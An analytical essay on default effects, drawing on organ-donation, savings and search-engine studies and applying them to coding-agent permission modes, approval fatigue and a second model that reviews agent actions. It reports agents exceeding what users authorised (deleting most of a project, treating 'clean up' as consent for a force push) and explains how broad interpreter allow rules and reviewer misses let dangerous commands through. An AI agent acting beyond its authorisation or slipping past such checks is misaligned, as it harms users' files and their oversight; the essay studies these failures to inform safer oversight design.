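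In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people online whether they would be organ donors if they moved to a new state. Some had to opt out of donating, some had to opt in, and the rest had to choose without a default. This last group helps separate the effect of defaults from people's preferences. The share who agreed to donate was 82% when they had to opt out, 79% when there was no default and 42% when they had to opt in. Respondents could change their answer with one click, so the physical effort of switching can't explain much of the gap.

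Of the 40-point default effect here, 37 points came from the opt-in default lowering consent below the active-choice rate. The opt-out default raised consent only three points above that rate, a difference that was not statistically significant. So a default effect can be large even when one of the two defaults matches what most people choose when asked. If the same were true of permission modes, either auto mode or Manual mode might be close to what users would pick anyway, and the other far from it. We can't tell which from the size of the default effect alone.

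Johnson and Goldstein took the gap as a sign that many people had no firm view. *In the Literature* (2005), a review in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, quotes their reasoning that defaults should have "little or no effect" when people have strong preferences. The respondents were also answering a hypothetical question. For real donation systems, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) concludes that presumed consent is only one of many factors that affect how many organs people donate and how many lives those organs save. It stresses investment in hospitals' capacity to recover and transplant organs. The number of registered donors doesn't show how many transplants take place, and the same caution applies to counts of sessions in auto mode.

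The best-designed study is *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018), a randomised experiment with 949 employees of Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. Half had 5% of their salary paid into a new savings account by default, and the rest contributed nothing unless they chose to. Separately, the researchers assigned each employee a bonus of 0%, 25% or 50% on whatever they saved. After two months, the employees who started at 5% were 40 percentage points more likely to be contributing. Matching that effect required a bonus of roughly 50%.

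Blumenstock and colleagues then looked for the cause by ruling out possible explanations. An open lottery decided who got which default, so employees had no reason to read it as advice. To change their rate, they only had to tell the human resources department, and they could do so by text message. Text reminders had no significant effect on switching. Only a financial consultation got people to leave their default, and the part most closely associated with switching was help calculating how much they would save at different rates. Employees who tended to put off tasks with immediate costs were also more likely to keep the default.

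The researchers conclude that people kept postponing the decision to avoid the work of thinking it through. Changing an agent's settings likewise takes more than a key press. A user who wonders whether to trust a second model with approvals has to guess how often it would miss a destructive command, and how bad that would be. Defaults may have larger effects elsewhere than in the Afghan study, which found a 40-point effect with implied endorsement removed, because most real defaults come from somebody whose opinion users might respect.

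In the trial by Blumenstock and colleagues, the default apparently changed what some employees wanted (*v* in the model), perhaps because they had got used to saving. After six months, the researchers removed the bonuses and asked every employee to choose whether to continue. Forty-five per cent chose to, and participation was 25% higher among those who had started with the 5% default. Two years later, that group still had larger savings balances.

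Famous results like these tend to be large. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 58 studies covering 73,675 people, Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. They wrote in Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* that people facing two options chose the preselected one 27% more often on average, and that defaults were about twice as effective as other interventions generally regarded as strong.

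But the studies' results varied widely. Several found no significant effect, and two found that making an option the default made people less likely to choose it. White, Jiang and Albarracín note in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) that the features the meta-analysis considered accounted for only 6.7% of the variation. Defaults worked better in consumer choices than in environmental ones, and better when people took them as a recommendation or as something they already had. The ease of staying with the default made no detectable difference. With so much variation unexplained, 0.68 is a poor forecast of the effect of any particular new setting.

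### Reasons to expect less

The published average effect is probably too high. Journals are more likely to print studies that found an effect, so a review of published work will miss many defaults that did nothing. In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges of all kinds and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier and colleagues replied the same year, in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, that statistically correcting for the missing studies reduced the estimate to almost zero (0.04).

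The correction for selective publication covers nudges in general, including labels and reminders, and some of these can work well even if the average effect is near zero. Selective publication can't easily explain a 40-point difference in a randomised trial of 949 people, but it could explain why researchers know of so many effects that large and so few failures. It seems safest to accept that defaults sometimes have very large effects while doubting that any particular new default will.

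How quickly people decide is another reason the effect of defaults varies. White and colleagues gave 122 online workers an extra ten cents and a chance to donate it to a children's cancer charity, with either donating or keeping the money as the default. They recorded how long each person took to decide, and in later experiments they limited some people to two seconds. Making donation the default increased donations most when people decided quickly, and had little or no effect when they took longer.

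Ten cents is a small stake, and pension enrolment is an obvious exception because people can take weeks to decide and the default still has a strong effect. White and colleagues also point to cases where slow decisions reversed the effect. In one, 52% of parents accepted a vaccination for their sons when it was the default and 75% when it wasn't. A developer who meets a new permission mode while fixing a bug will probably decide in seconds. The default should have less influence on a team that spends a week evaluating the same tool before adopting it.

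Even a strong effect may fade. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American firms that had introduced automatic enrolment in pensions, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. They first used an approach like that of the early studies, looking at the first year and assuming that 85% of employees accept the yearly increases, and estimated that saving rose by 2.6% of income. When they tracked what employees actually did and what happened to the money, the increase was 0.6%.

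Part of the shortfall arose because employees without automatic enrolment raised their own contributions faster than the automatically enrolled did, and closed much of the gap over the years. People also refused the default more often than earlier work had assumed. In a wider set of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase, and the figure was 29% by the third. Acceptance was higher, around 60%, in plans run by the fund manager Vanguard. Choi and colleagues suggest that the employees in their own sample may have been more aware of each increase.

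The other losses are peculiar to pensions. Employees who leave a firm early forfeit some of their employer's contributions, and departing employees cash out 42% of balances. Permission settings have no real counterpart to either, so we shouldn't expect a default's effect on agents to shrink by the same three quarters. Catching up does carry over. Choi and colleagues cite Choukhmane's estimate that, among workers who stay at a firm, automatic enrolment stops adding to total contributions after the first year. If employees can catch up on a pension they seldom look at, developers who want auto mode could presumably switch to it much faster in a tool they use every day.

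Experience may weaken defaults as well. Löfgren and colleagues (*Are experienced people affected by a pre-set default option*, 2012) offered people registering for a conference of environmental economists the option to pay to offset the carbon emissions from their travel. They varied whether paying was the default and found no significant effect. The registrants thought about carbon offsets for a living and presumably knew what they wanted before they saw the form. This was one small experiment on an unusual group, but it may be relevant to experienced programmers, who are also an unusual group.

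### What happened when people changed their search engine

Browser settings resemble permission settings more closely than pensions do. People use a search engine every day, they can change the default in a few clicks, and one company's decision affects a very large number of users. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment to find out why Google's users stay with Google. They recruited 2,354 American desktop users, recorded their searches with a browser extension for about two months, and analysed the 1,461 who met their conditions and stayed to the end. At the start, 96% of them used Google.

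The researchers assigned Google users to different groups at random. Three of the groups are the most informative here.

| Group | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Asked which search engine people wanted as their default and guided them through setting it | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Default change | Paid $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | Of those who accepted, 46% still used Bing after two months |
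| Switch bonus | Paid people, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again | Of those who switched, 33% kept Bing |

Nearly everyone in the active-choice group chose Google when choosing took no effort and they were paying attention to the question. On its own, this result suggests that the default hardly matters, but the results from the default-change group suggest that it does. After two days, people in that group had no reason to stay with Bing except that it was now their default, yet 66% of those who had accepted the money were still using it after a week and 60% after two weeks. When the researchers later asked some of the remaining Bing users why, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing.

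Both results make sense because a default changes the outcome only for people who would otherwise choose something else. Google was the default for people who mostly wanted Google, so few of them had a reason to switch. When Bing became the default, it was given to many people who wanted Google, and a good number of them never switched back. A company that tested only active choice on its existing users could easily conclude that its default had no influence.

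The switch-bonus group made the same active choice as the first group, but after two weeks of using Bing, so its results show how much people learned from the experience. A third of those who had switched chose to keep Bing. Two thirds of those who kept it told the researchers that it was better than they had expected, which Google's position as the default had prevented them from finding out.

Allcott and colleagues used these comparisons to estimate a model that separates the switching cost from inattention, meaning that a person never considers the setting. They put the switching cost at less than half a cent per two weeks, but estimated that 34% of users were permanently inattentive and would keep any default. The others had an 82% chance of considering the choice in a given two weeks.

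Inattention changes the simple model a good deal. Let *φ* be the share of users who never consider the setting. All of them keep the default, and the rest behave as before, so:

default effect = *φ* + (1 − *φ*) × P(−*k* ≤ *v* ≤ *k*)

If the switching cost is close to zero, almost nobody is in the band, and the default effect is *φ*. In the earlier example of 100 users, 60 prefer auto mode and 40 prefer Manual mode. If 34% of each group never consider their permission mode, about 40 people end up in auto mode when Manual mode is the default, and about 74 when auto mode is the default. Of the 34 people who move, about 20 get the mode they wanted, and the other 14 would have preferred Manual mode.

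Unlike in the simpler model, someone who never thinks about a setting can be stuck with one they would strongly dislike if they did. In the researchers' simulation, making Bing the default in every browser raises its market share by 39 percentage points but leaves consumers worse off by $73 each per year, because many would use Bing despite strongly preferring Google.

The 34% can't be applied directly to coding agents. The participants were people who take paid online surveys, and many of them barely distinguished between the two products, since a $1 payment was enough to move 31% of searches to Bing for two weeks. The 2019 meta-analysis likewise uses search engines as an example of a choice people don't care about deeply. Most developers probably have stronger feelings about an agent that interrupts them all afternoon or deletes their files.

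### What this implies for permission modes

Frequent use should make people less likely to keep a default, but the effect should be stronger for Manual mode than for auto mode. A developer who dislikes Manual mode has to answer its prompts dozens of times a day, and the prompts are a reminder that another setting exists. The Afghan employees put off a tedious decision whose benefits lay months away, but developers have much less reason to procrastinate because switching to auto mode brings relief from the very next prompt.

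When auto mode works as intended, nothing happens that would make a user think about permissions, and someone who would rather approve commands personally may not notice how many have run without approval. Inattention could therefore be higher under an auto default than under a Manual one. Suppose it is 10% under a Manual default and 34% under an auto default, and that 60 of 100 users again prefer auto. Then 54 people use auto mode under the Manual default and about 74 under the auto default. The default effect has fallen from 34 points to 20, but about 14 of those 20 points are people who would rather be in Manual mode. A smaller default effect therefore need not mean a better match with what users want. These numbers are invented, and the true rates could differ in either direction.

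Easy switching is less of a safeguard than it looks. Leaving auto mode in Claude Code takes only a key press, but Allcott and colleagues found a lasting default effect even when switching took almost no effort. The key press also changes only the current session, so a developer who remembers it in two sessions out of three will still run a third of their sessions in auto mode.

The effect of expertise is harder to judge. Programmers are used to changing settings, and those who have used several agents may know how much supervision they want, as the economists did with carbon offsets. But someone can know how to write software without knowing how often a reviewing model lets a harmful command through. Familiarity wasn't enough in the search experiment either. Participants made about 11 searches a day, yet many didn't go back to the engine they preferred. I expect the default to matter least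 to developers who have already tried both modes on their own work, and most to people who have recently started using agents.

Implied endorsement probably strengthens the auto default in particular, because users can't easily check how safe a reviewing model is and the developer's choice is one of the few pieces of evidence they have. In *A Reasons-based Framework for Understanding Default Effects*, Tannenbaum compares defaults that do nothing, such as leaving employees out of a savings plan, with defaults that act for people, such as enrolling them. People seem especially likely to keep the default under automatic enrolment, which Tannenbaum attributes to the different information the two kinds of default convey. Auto mode resembles enrolment because the agent goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, and a company that makes it the default appears to be vouching for it. Users may see a manual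 default more as ordinary caution than as advice.

But endorsement works only on people who trust the source. White and colleagues list a study in which sceptical consumers moved away from the default settings on products such as computers. A developer who suspects that Anthropic prefers auto mode because it leads people to use the agent more could react the same way.

Starting points should also lead users who joined at different times to prefer different modes. Someone who has spent a year in Manual mode is used to reading commands before they run, and would feel the loss of that control in auto mode. Someone who installed Claude Code in September 2026 may have known only auto mode, and would see Manual mode as a series of interruptions. If starting points matter as much here as they did for light bulbs, the two could settle in different modes even with the same job and attitude to risk.

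## How repeated prompts lead users to loosen their settings

A user can leave Manual mode with a few key presses, but many people loosen it gradually instead. They approve prompts faster, then tell the program, one command at a time, to stop asking.

### From the first prompt to bypass mode

Suppose the developer with the failing test is new to Claude Code and starts in Manual mode. On the first day, the developer reads every command. A few weeks later, most prompts are for commands the developer has approved many times, and reading them feels like a waste of time. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that they were quite concerned with permissions at first, but the requests all began to look similar, and "after that, I stopped caring." Another saw no point in using an agent if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

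Choosing "yes, and don't ask again" takes no longer than approving once, and approving a chain of commands this way can create up to five allow rules, according to Anthropic's documentation. But each rule covers only one family of commands, and the agent keeps proposing commands from new families. A developer who tires of this can write a broader rule by hand, such as one that allows every command starting with `python`. If there are still too many prompts, the developer can switch to bypass mode, which removes nearly all of them.

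Many Claude Code users had taken some of these steps by June 2026, when Manual mode was still the default. Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The share of users with rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, though some growth is expected because saved rules accumulate.

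These figures fit the sequence but don't prove that individual users follow it. The 62% combines a mild choice with the most permissive one. The earlier bypass mode figure, a quarter of interactive sessions, counts sessions rather than people, so heavy users weigh more. Some people probably go straight to bypass mode on their first day, while others stop after a few narrow rules.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe much the same behaviour in Codex. They write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frustration with approvals leads users to switch to full access, write overly permissive rules, or approve commands they don't fully understand. In OpenAI's internal traffic, they found a "sizable minority" of users who allowed every command starting with "python". One settings file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another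 copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

Users can also loosen a setting for one task and forget about it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In one, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up some duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the reports. That count doesn't measure how risky automatic approval is, because people rarely file a report when nothing goes wrong.

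### Why a rule for Python allows almost everything

Python is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. An allow rule for `python` checks only that a command starts with that word. The rest of the command can contain code or name a file that the agent wrote. That code can delete folders, read passwords, send data over the internet or start any other program on the machine.

Suppose the developer has a rule that allows Python but none for `rm`, the usual command for deleting files. The developer sees a prompt if the agent tries to remove a folder with `rm`, but not if it removes the same folder with a line of Python. A deny rule for `rm` wouldn't help, because it also matches the text of the command rather than what the command does. Even the special check that protects the home directory covers only `rm` and `rmdir`, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes.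 This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to evade the rules, since a short script is often the most convenient way to do a job.

The rule permits less than bypass mode does. Edits made with the agent's own editing tool still trigger prompts, as do commands that start with other words. A developer who keeps seeing these prompts may reasonably believe that the agent will ask for approval before doing anything important.

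According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every shell command outright and another 43% had interpreter rules, which the company considers essentially equivalent. The announcement doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active command-line users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule let the agent run almost any command, whereas if they are percentages of rule writers, about half did.

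UpGuard (2026), a security company, found lower figures than Anthropic's in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. Of these files, 14.5% allowed any Python command, 14.4% allowed any command for Node.js, which runs JavaScript, and 22.2% allowed any use of `rm`. Each file belongs to one project, so a developer who allowed Python in only one of five projects would add four files without the rule. This may explain part of the difference. Developers normally keep these files private, and those who publish them may not be typical.

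Some of UpGuard's concerns are out of date. It warned that 29% of the files allowed `find`, a search command that can also delete files or run other programs, but Claude Code now prompts before those uses even when a rule allows `find`. Its finding that only 1.1% of the files contained any deny rule is harder to dismiss. Users had written many exceptions to Manual mode but almost no new restrictions.

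### How carefully people read the prompts

People respond less to a signal the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Software companies had noticed the problem long before AI agents. Microsoft's *User Account Control*, a 2008 post about the approval pop-ups in Windows Vista, includes the question "Doesn't everyone just click 'continue'?" Salerno and colleagues summarise studies of Android phones, which found that people paid limited attention to permission requests and understood them poorly. Research on browser warnings found that a warning's design affected how people responded, and that repeated exposure could reduce their attention.

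Requests from coding agents are harder to judge than those from phone apps. An Android app asks for a known resource, such as the camera, while an agent asks to run a command it has just composed. The user has to decide whether the command is dangerous and whether the task needs it, often with little help from the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in production systems show a raw command on a single line. Zhong and colleagues cite `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the file contains.

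Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners about how they deal with such requests. The 107 people who answered these questions could choose more than one response.

| What respondents said they do | Share |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file is named | 31.8% |
| Look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. The interviews suggest that some of these people had used the same agent long enough to trust it, some had too many requests to read, and others were working to a deadline or relying on a sandbox to contain mistakes. But one interviewee had grown more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

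People seem to pay more attention to some requests than others. In the survey, 76.6% said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it works only if users can recognize dangerous requests. Someone who checks `rm` carefully may still approve `python3 setup.py` without checking it, even though that script could also delete files.

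When asked what they would never grant an agent, 61.7% of respondents chose access to sensitive data, 58.9% email or other personal information, and 56.1% administrator rights. Fewer (23.4%) ruled out deletion. A rule that allows Python conflicts with the first two limits because, unless a sandbox prevents it, a Python script can read any file the developer can, including a password file the developer never meant to share.

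These are self-reports from people recruited through professional contacts and social media, so they may overstate how careful ordinary users are. The answers are also somewhat inconsistent, since 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions but fewer than half said they read requests carefully.

### When a user leaves Manual mode

The switching model in the previous section treated *v*, the value of auto mode over Manual mode, as a fixed amount. In practice it depends on how many prompts the user has to answer. Let *n* be the number of prompts a day and *c* the time each one costs. Let *b* be the value, also in minutes, that the user places on a day of personal control, and *d* the number of days they expect to go on using the agent. Then:

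*v* = *d* × (*c* × *n* − *b*)

As before, the user leaves Manual mode if *v* is greater than the switching cost, *k*. If the daily burden of the prompts is less than the value of the control, the user stays in Manual mode, however easy it is to switch.

Suppose a user would spend four minutes a day to keep control, each prompt takes ten seconds to read, and switching to a looser setting takes five minutes. Leaving out the time to switch, the user breaks even at 24 prompts a day. Any prompts beyond that are for routine commands, so they take time without giving the user more control.

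Habituation changes the tradeoff between interruption and control because prompts still interrupt users who have stopped reading them. Suppose clicking through a prompt without reading it takes three seconds and provides no control.

| Prompts a day | Share read | Time spent | Value of control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | All | 2 min | 4 min | Stays |
| 20 | All | 3 min 20 s | 4 min | Stays |
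| 20 | One in five | 1 min 28 s | 48 s | Leaves; recovers the effort in 8 days |
| 60 | All | 10 min | 4 min | Leaves; recovers the effort in 1 day |

The users in the two middle rows get the same number of prompts. The user who reads them all has a reason to stay in Manual mode, but the user who has stopped reading most of them has a reason to leave, even though the prompts now take less time. Fatigue can therefore lead users to leave Manual mode when they would have valued it if they had kept paying attention.

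Allow rules reduce *n*. If the user with 60 prompts writes a Python rule that removes 40 of them, the remaining 20 take 3 minutes and 20 seconds to read, and staying in Manual mode seems worthwhile again. But that assumes the user still thinks the control Manual mode provides is worth four minutes. A user who understood how much the Python rule lets the agent do without asking would value the remaining control less. A broad rule can therefore keep people in Manual mode after the mode has stopped protecting them much.

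### Why few users are prompted to return

The regular reminders users get in Manual mode nearly disappear once a model approves actions. Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions inside OpenAI stopped for human approval about 200 times less often with Codex's reviewing model turned on than under manual approval.

A rough calculation shows how much the number of prompts could matter. Suppose a user gets 60 prompts a day and has a 1% chance, an invented figure, of reconsidering the setting at each one. After five working days, or 300 prompts, the chance that they have never reconsidered it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With 1/200 as many prompts, they would see one or two that week, and the chance would still be above 98%. It would take nearly four years of work to fall to 5%. People may take more notice of a rare prompt than a routine one, but each rare prompt would have to be far more likely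 to make them reconsider to offset the difference in number.

The interruptions also encourage different changes depending on the mode. In Manual mode, they make auto mode more attractive. In auto mode, Claude Code notifies the user when the second model blocks an action and lists the action so the user can approve it. A justified block shows the user that auto mode is working, while a false alarm gives the user a reason to want less review.

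Users have the best reason to return to Manual mode when the second model allows a harmful action. But they get no notification, because the model didn't detect the harm, and have to discover it from the damage. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of harm, and where the time of discovery was known, users noticed immediately in 83% of cases, noticed later in 10% and remained unaware in 8%. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, since somebody has to notice a problem to report it. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were permanent.

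Allow rules work the same way within Manual mode. Once a developer has allowed all Python commands, they no longer see the prompts that might have reminded them of that decision. They can list the saved rules at any time, but they have no reason to during routine work.

### Whether approving nearly everything is reasonable

In March 2026, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic concluded that many users were approving prompts reflexively. But it conceded that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, and if so, a careful user should approve most of them.

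If one request in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of requests and someone who never reads them approves 100%, so it's hard to tell the two apart reliably by approval rate. Codex's reviewing model examines every request it receives, and it also approves about 99%. In an illustration by Trębacz and colleagues based on OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review and the model rejected seven. Claude Code users rejected a larger share, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Codex sends only actions that would leave its sandbox for review, and a person may reject a harmless command because the agent is going about the task the wrong way.

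Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of permission requests and 39% of plans, and takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. They probably do, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Users who want to change a plan choose "No, keep planning" and explain what to alter, so many of these rejections are ordinary revisions. The high rejection rate for plans doesn't mean that users should reject more commands.

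The rise from 93% to 97%, which means rejections fell from seven in 100 to three, is a little more informative. Over the same months, users were adding allow rules, which remove routine prompts first. The remaining prompts should have been harder to approve, so the approval rate should have fallen if users had judged each one on its merits. The rate could also have risen because the agents improved, or because the people most likely to reject commands stopped using Manual mode.

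Showing people a request they should reject is a much better test of attention than measuring their approval rate. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, human review caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which is strong evidence of inattention.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same people over time as they reviewed agents' work on GitHub. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from coding agents over seven months. With reviews ranked by the reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth to 42.4% in the latest, while the average number of line-specific comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of pull requests written by humans fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents'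 pull requests weren't getting smaller either.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation over justified trust, mainly because reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. I find that argument weak. Someone who approves a change has less to comment on than someone who wants it rewritten, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if reviewers still read every line. The researchers also didn't measure code quality, and the agents received updates during the study. Approval rose with each reviewer's experience more than with the calendar date, which makes it less likely that better agents explain the whole increase. But reviewers could also have learned from experience, correctly, that an agent was reliable on their project.

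The evidence suggests both that most requests are harmless and that users pay little attention to them. If one request in 200 is dangerous, a user who approves everything makes the right decision 199 times out of 200, and can't tell from that record that they would miss the dangerous one.

Users who add a broad allow rule or switch to bypass mode may therefore be acting out of either justified trust or fatigue. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether. For engineers like these, defaulting to auto mode rather than Manual mode could increase oversight, though it would reduce oversight for those who were still reading every prompt.

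## What changes when a second model approves actions

Auto mode can add or remove oversight, depending on how carefully the user would have answered the prompts and how often the second model makes a wrong decision. Published estimates of its error rate vary widely. Auto mode let through 11% of dangerous commands in one test and 81% of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised in another. The two tests used very different kinds of action, which explains much of the gap.

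### From a proposed action to a decision

In a case Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a developer in auto mode asks the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of the code. The agent lists the branches, picks those that match a pattern, and proposes a command to delete them from the shared copy of the repository.

The second model reviews most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, unless one of the user's rules already allows or blocks them. It doesn't review reads or ordinary project edits. It would therefore review a command to delete the branches, but not one to list them. Anthropic exempts project edits because reviewing each one would slow down ordinary coding, and users can inspect them later through version control.

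The second model gets the user's messages, the agent's actions so far (apart from simple lookups) and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't get the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic removes the explanations because they could sway the second model into approving something, and the results because a file or web page may contain hostile instructions. When the company tried including both, the second model got worse at catching overreach. But leaving them out also limits what it can check. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent proposes cancelling a job by its number, the second model can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

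The review has two passes. In the first, the model answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to lean towards blocking. Most actions clear this pass and run. If the model flags an action, it reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. Both passes use criteria that Anthropic wrote: a list of things to block, a list of exceptions, and rules for judging whether the user authorised the action. The model should block the branch deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is hard to reverse, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

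After a block, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. The user can approve the action from the list of recent blocks or by typing an approval in the conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation, a typed approval must name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch. A typed approval normally covers only one action. For a few kinds of action, such as sending secrets to an outside service, a typed approval is never enough, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

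The agent goes back to asking the user for approval after the second model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and users can't change these limits. Repeated blocks usually mean the second model lacks information about the user's systems, which the user has.

### False alarms and misses

A reviewer can block a harmless action (a false positive) or let a dangerous one through (a false negative). Anthropic published rates for both in March 2026. It measured false positives on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured false negatives on 52 real overreaching actions, which an employee had rejected at the time or somebody had flagged afterwards, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

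| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Per 10,000 ordinary actions, the second pass cuts false alarms from 850 to 40. It also lets through about five of the 52 overreaching actions that the first pass had stopped. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions for everyone who uses the mode, though some users, such as a bank, might have preferred the opposite.

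The 17% figure is rough because it represents about nine of 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic has since changed the reviewing model and given it more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work, but its August announcement has no new figure for the same test.

How often a block is justified depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose one action in 200 is dangerous, as in the earlier illustration. Out of 10,000 actions, 50 are dangerous, and the model blocks about 41 of them and misses nine. It also blocks 40 of the 9,950 harmless ones. About half of the blocks that users see would be false alarms, even with a false positive rate of 0.4%. That is tolerable because a false alarm usually requires only one retry, but users could learn to approve blocked actions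 without much thought.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It concluded that auto mode is a large improvement for people who would otherwise use bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

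### The experiment with 1,053 testers

By August, Anthropic had compared auto mode with people who answer permission prompts themselves. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

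The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved and allowed six that the tester had blocked. It follows that both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked the remaining 110.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
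| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Judging by the table, if someone like these testers also checked everything that auto mode let through, the number of commands caught would rise from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode also caught, but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that got past the model seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Adding an inattentive person to auto mode would bring back the interruptions and add very little safety.

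People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits the evidence on approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare people who saw it early with different people who saw it late. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop.

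The test setting probably lowered the human score. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and developers have more reason to stop and read a command that would delete a week of their own work. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than usual, but that would have helped only if they had guessed that the prompts mattered.

The 13.6% catch rate describes average reviewers, and some people do much better. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, describes a browser game in which players decided which of an agent's commands to approve. They caught about two thirds of the threats. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the commands were different and the players, unlike the testers, knew what they were looking for. Still, people who expect threats can evidently catch far more of them. A developer can't easily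 stay that alert for a whole working day in which nearly every request is harmless.

A catch rate also doesn't measure how often a reviewer blocks safe commands. A reviewer who rejected every command would have caught all 1,053. Anthropic's announcement gives no false alarm rate for either side of the experiment, although the 0.4% from March suggests that auto mode didn't get its score by blocking everything. The announcement also doesn't give the number of different dangerous commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, the 89% would depend heavily on which ones they were.

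The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog the day after the announcement that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. He also noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wanted independent confirmation, particularly of Anthropic's claims about hostile instructions. He seems right about the main comparison, at least for people who have stopped reading their prompts, because a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for the artificial setting to explain. The experiment did not compare auto mode with people who still read them.

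### What selection could do to the flagged sessions

Anthropic's other comparison used real work sessions. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data with the company. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something such as deleting rows from a business's live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least level 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

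These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so a difference in how often each mode's sessions are flagged could produce the gap by itself. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 24 in each contain serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flag 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes are equally safe. These counts are invented, and the bias could equally make auto mode look less safe than it is. Comparing the modes requires the number of sessions in each, flagged and unflagged, which the announcement doesn't include.

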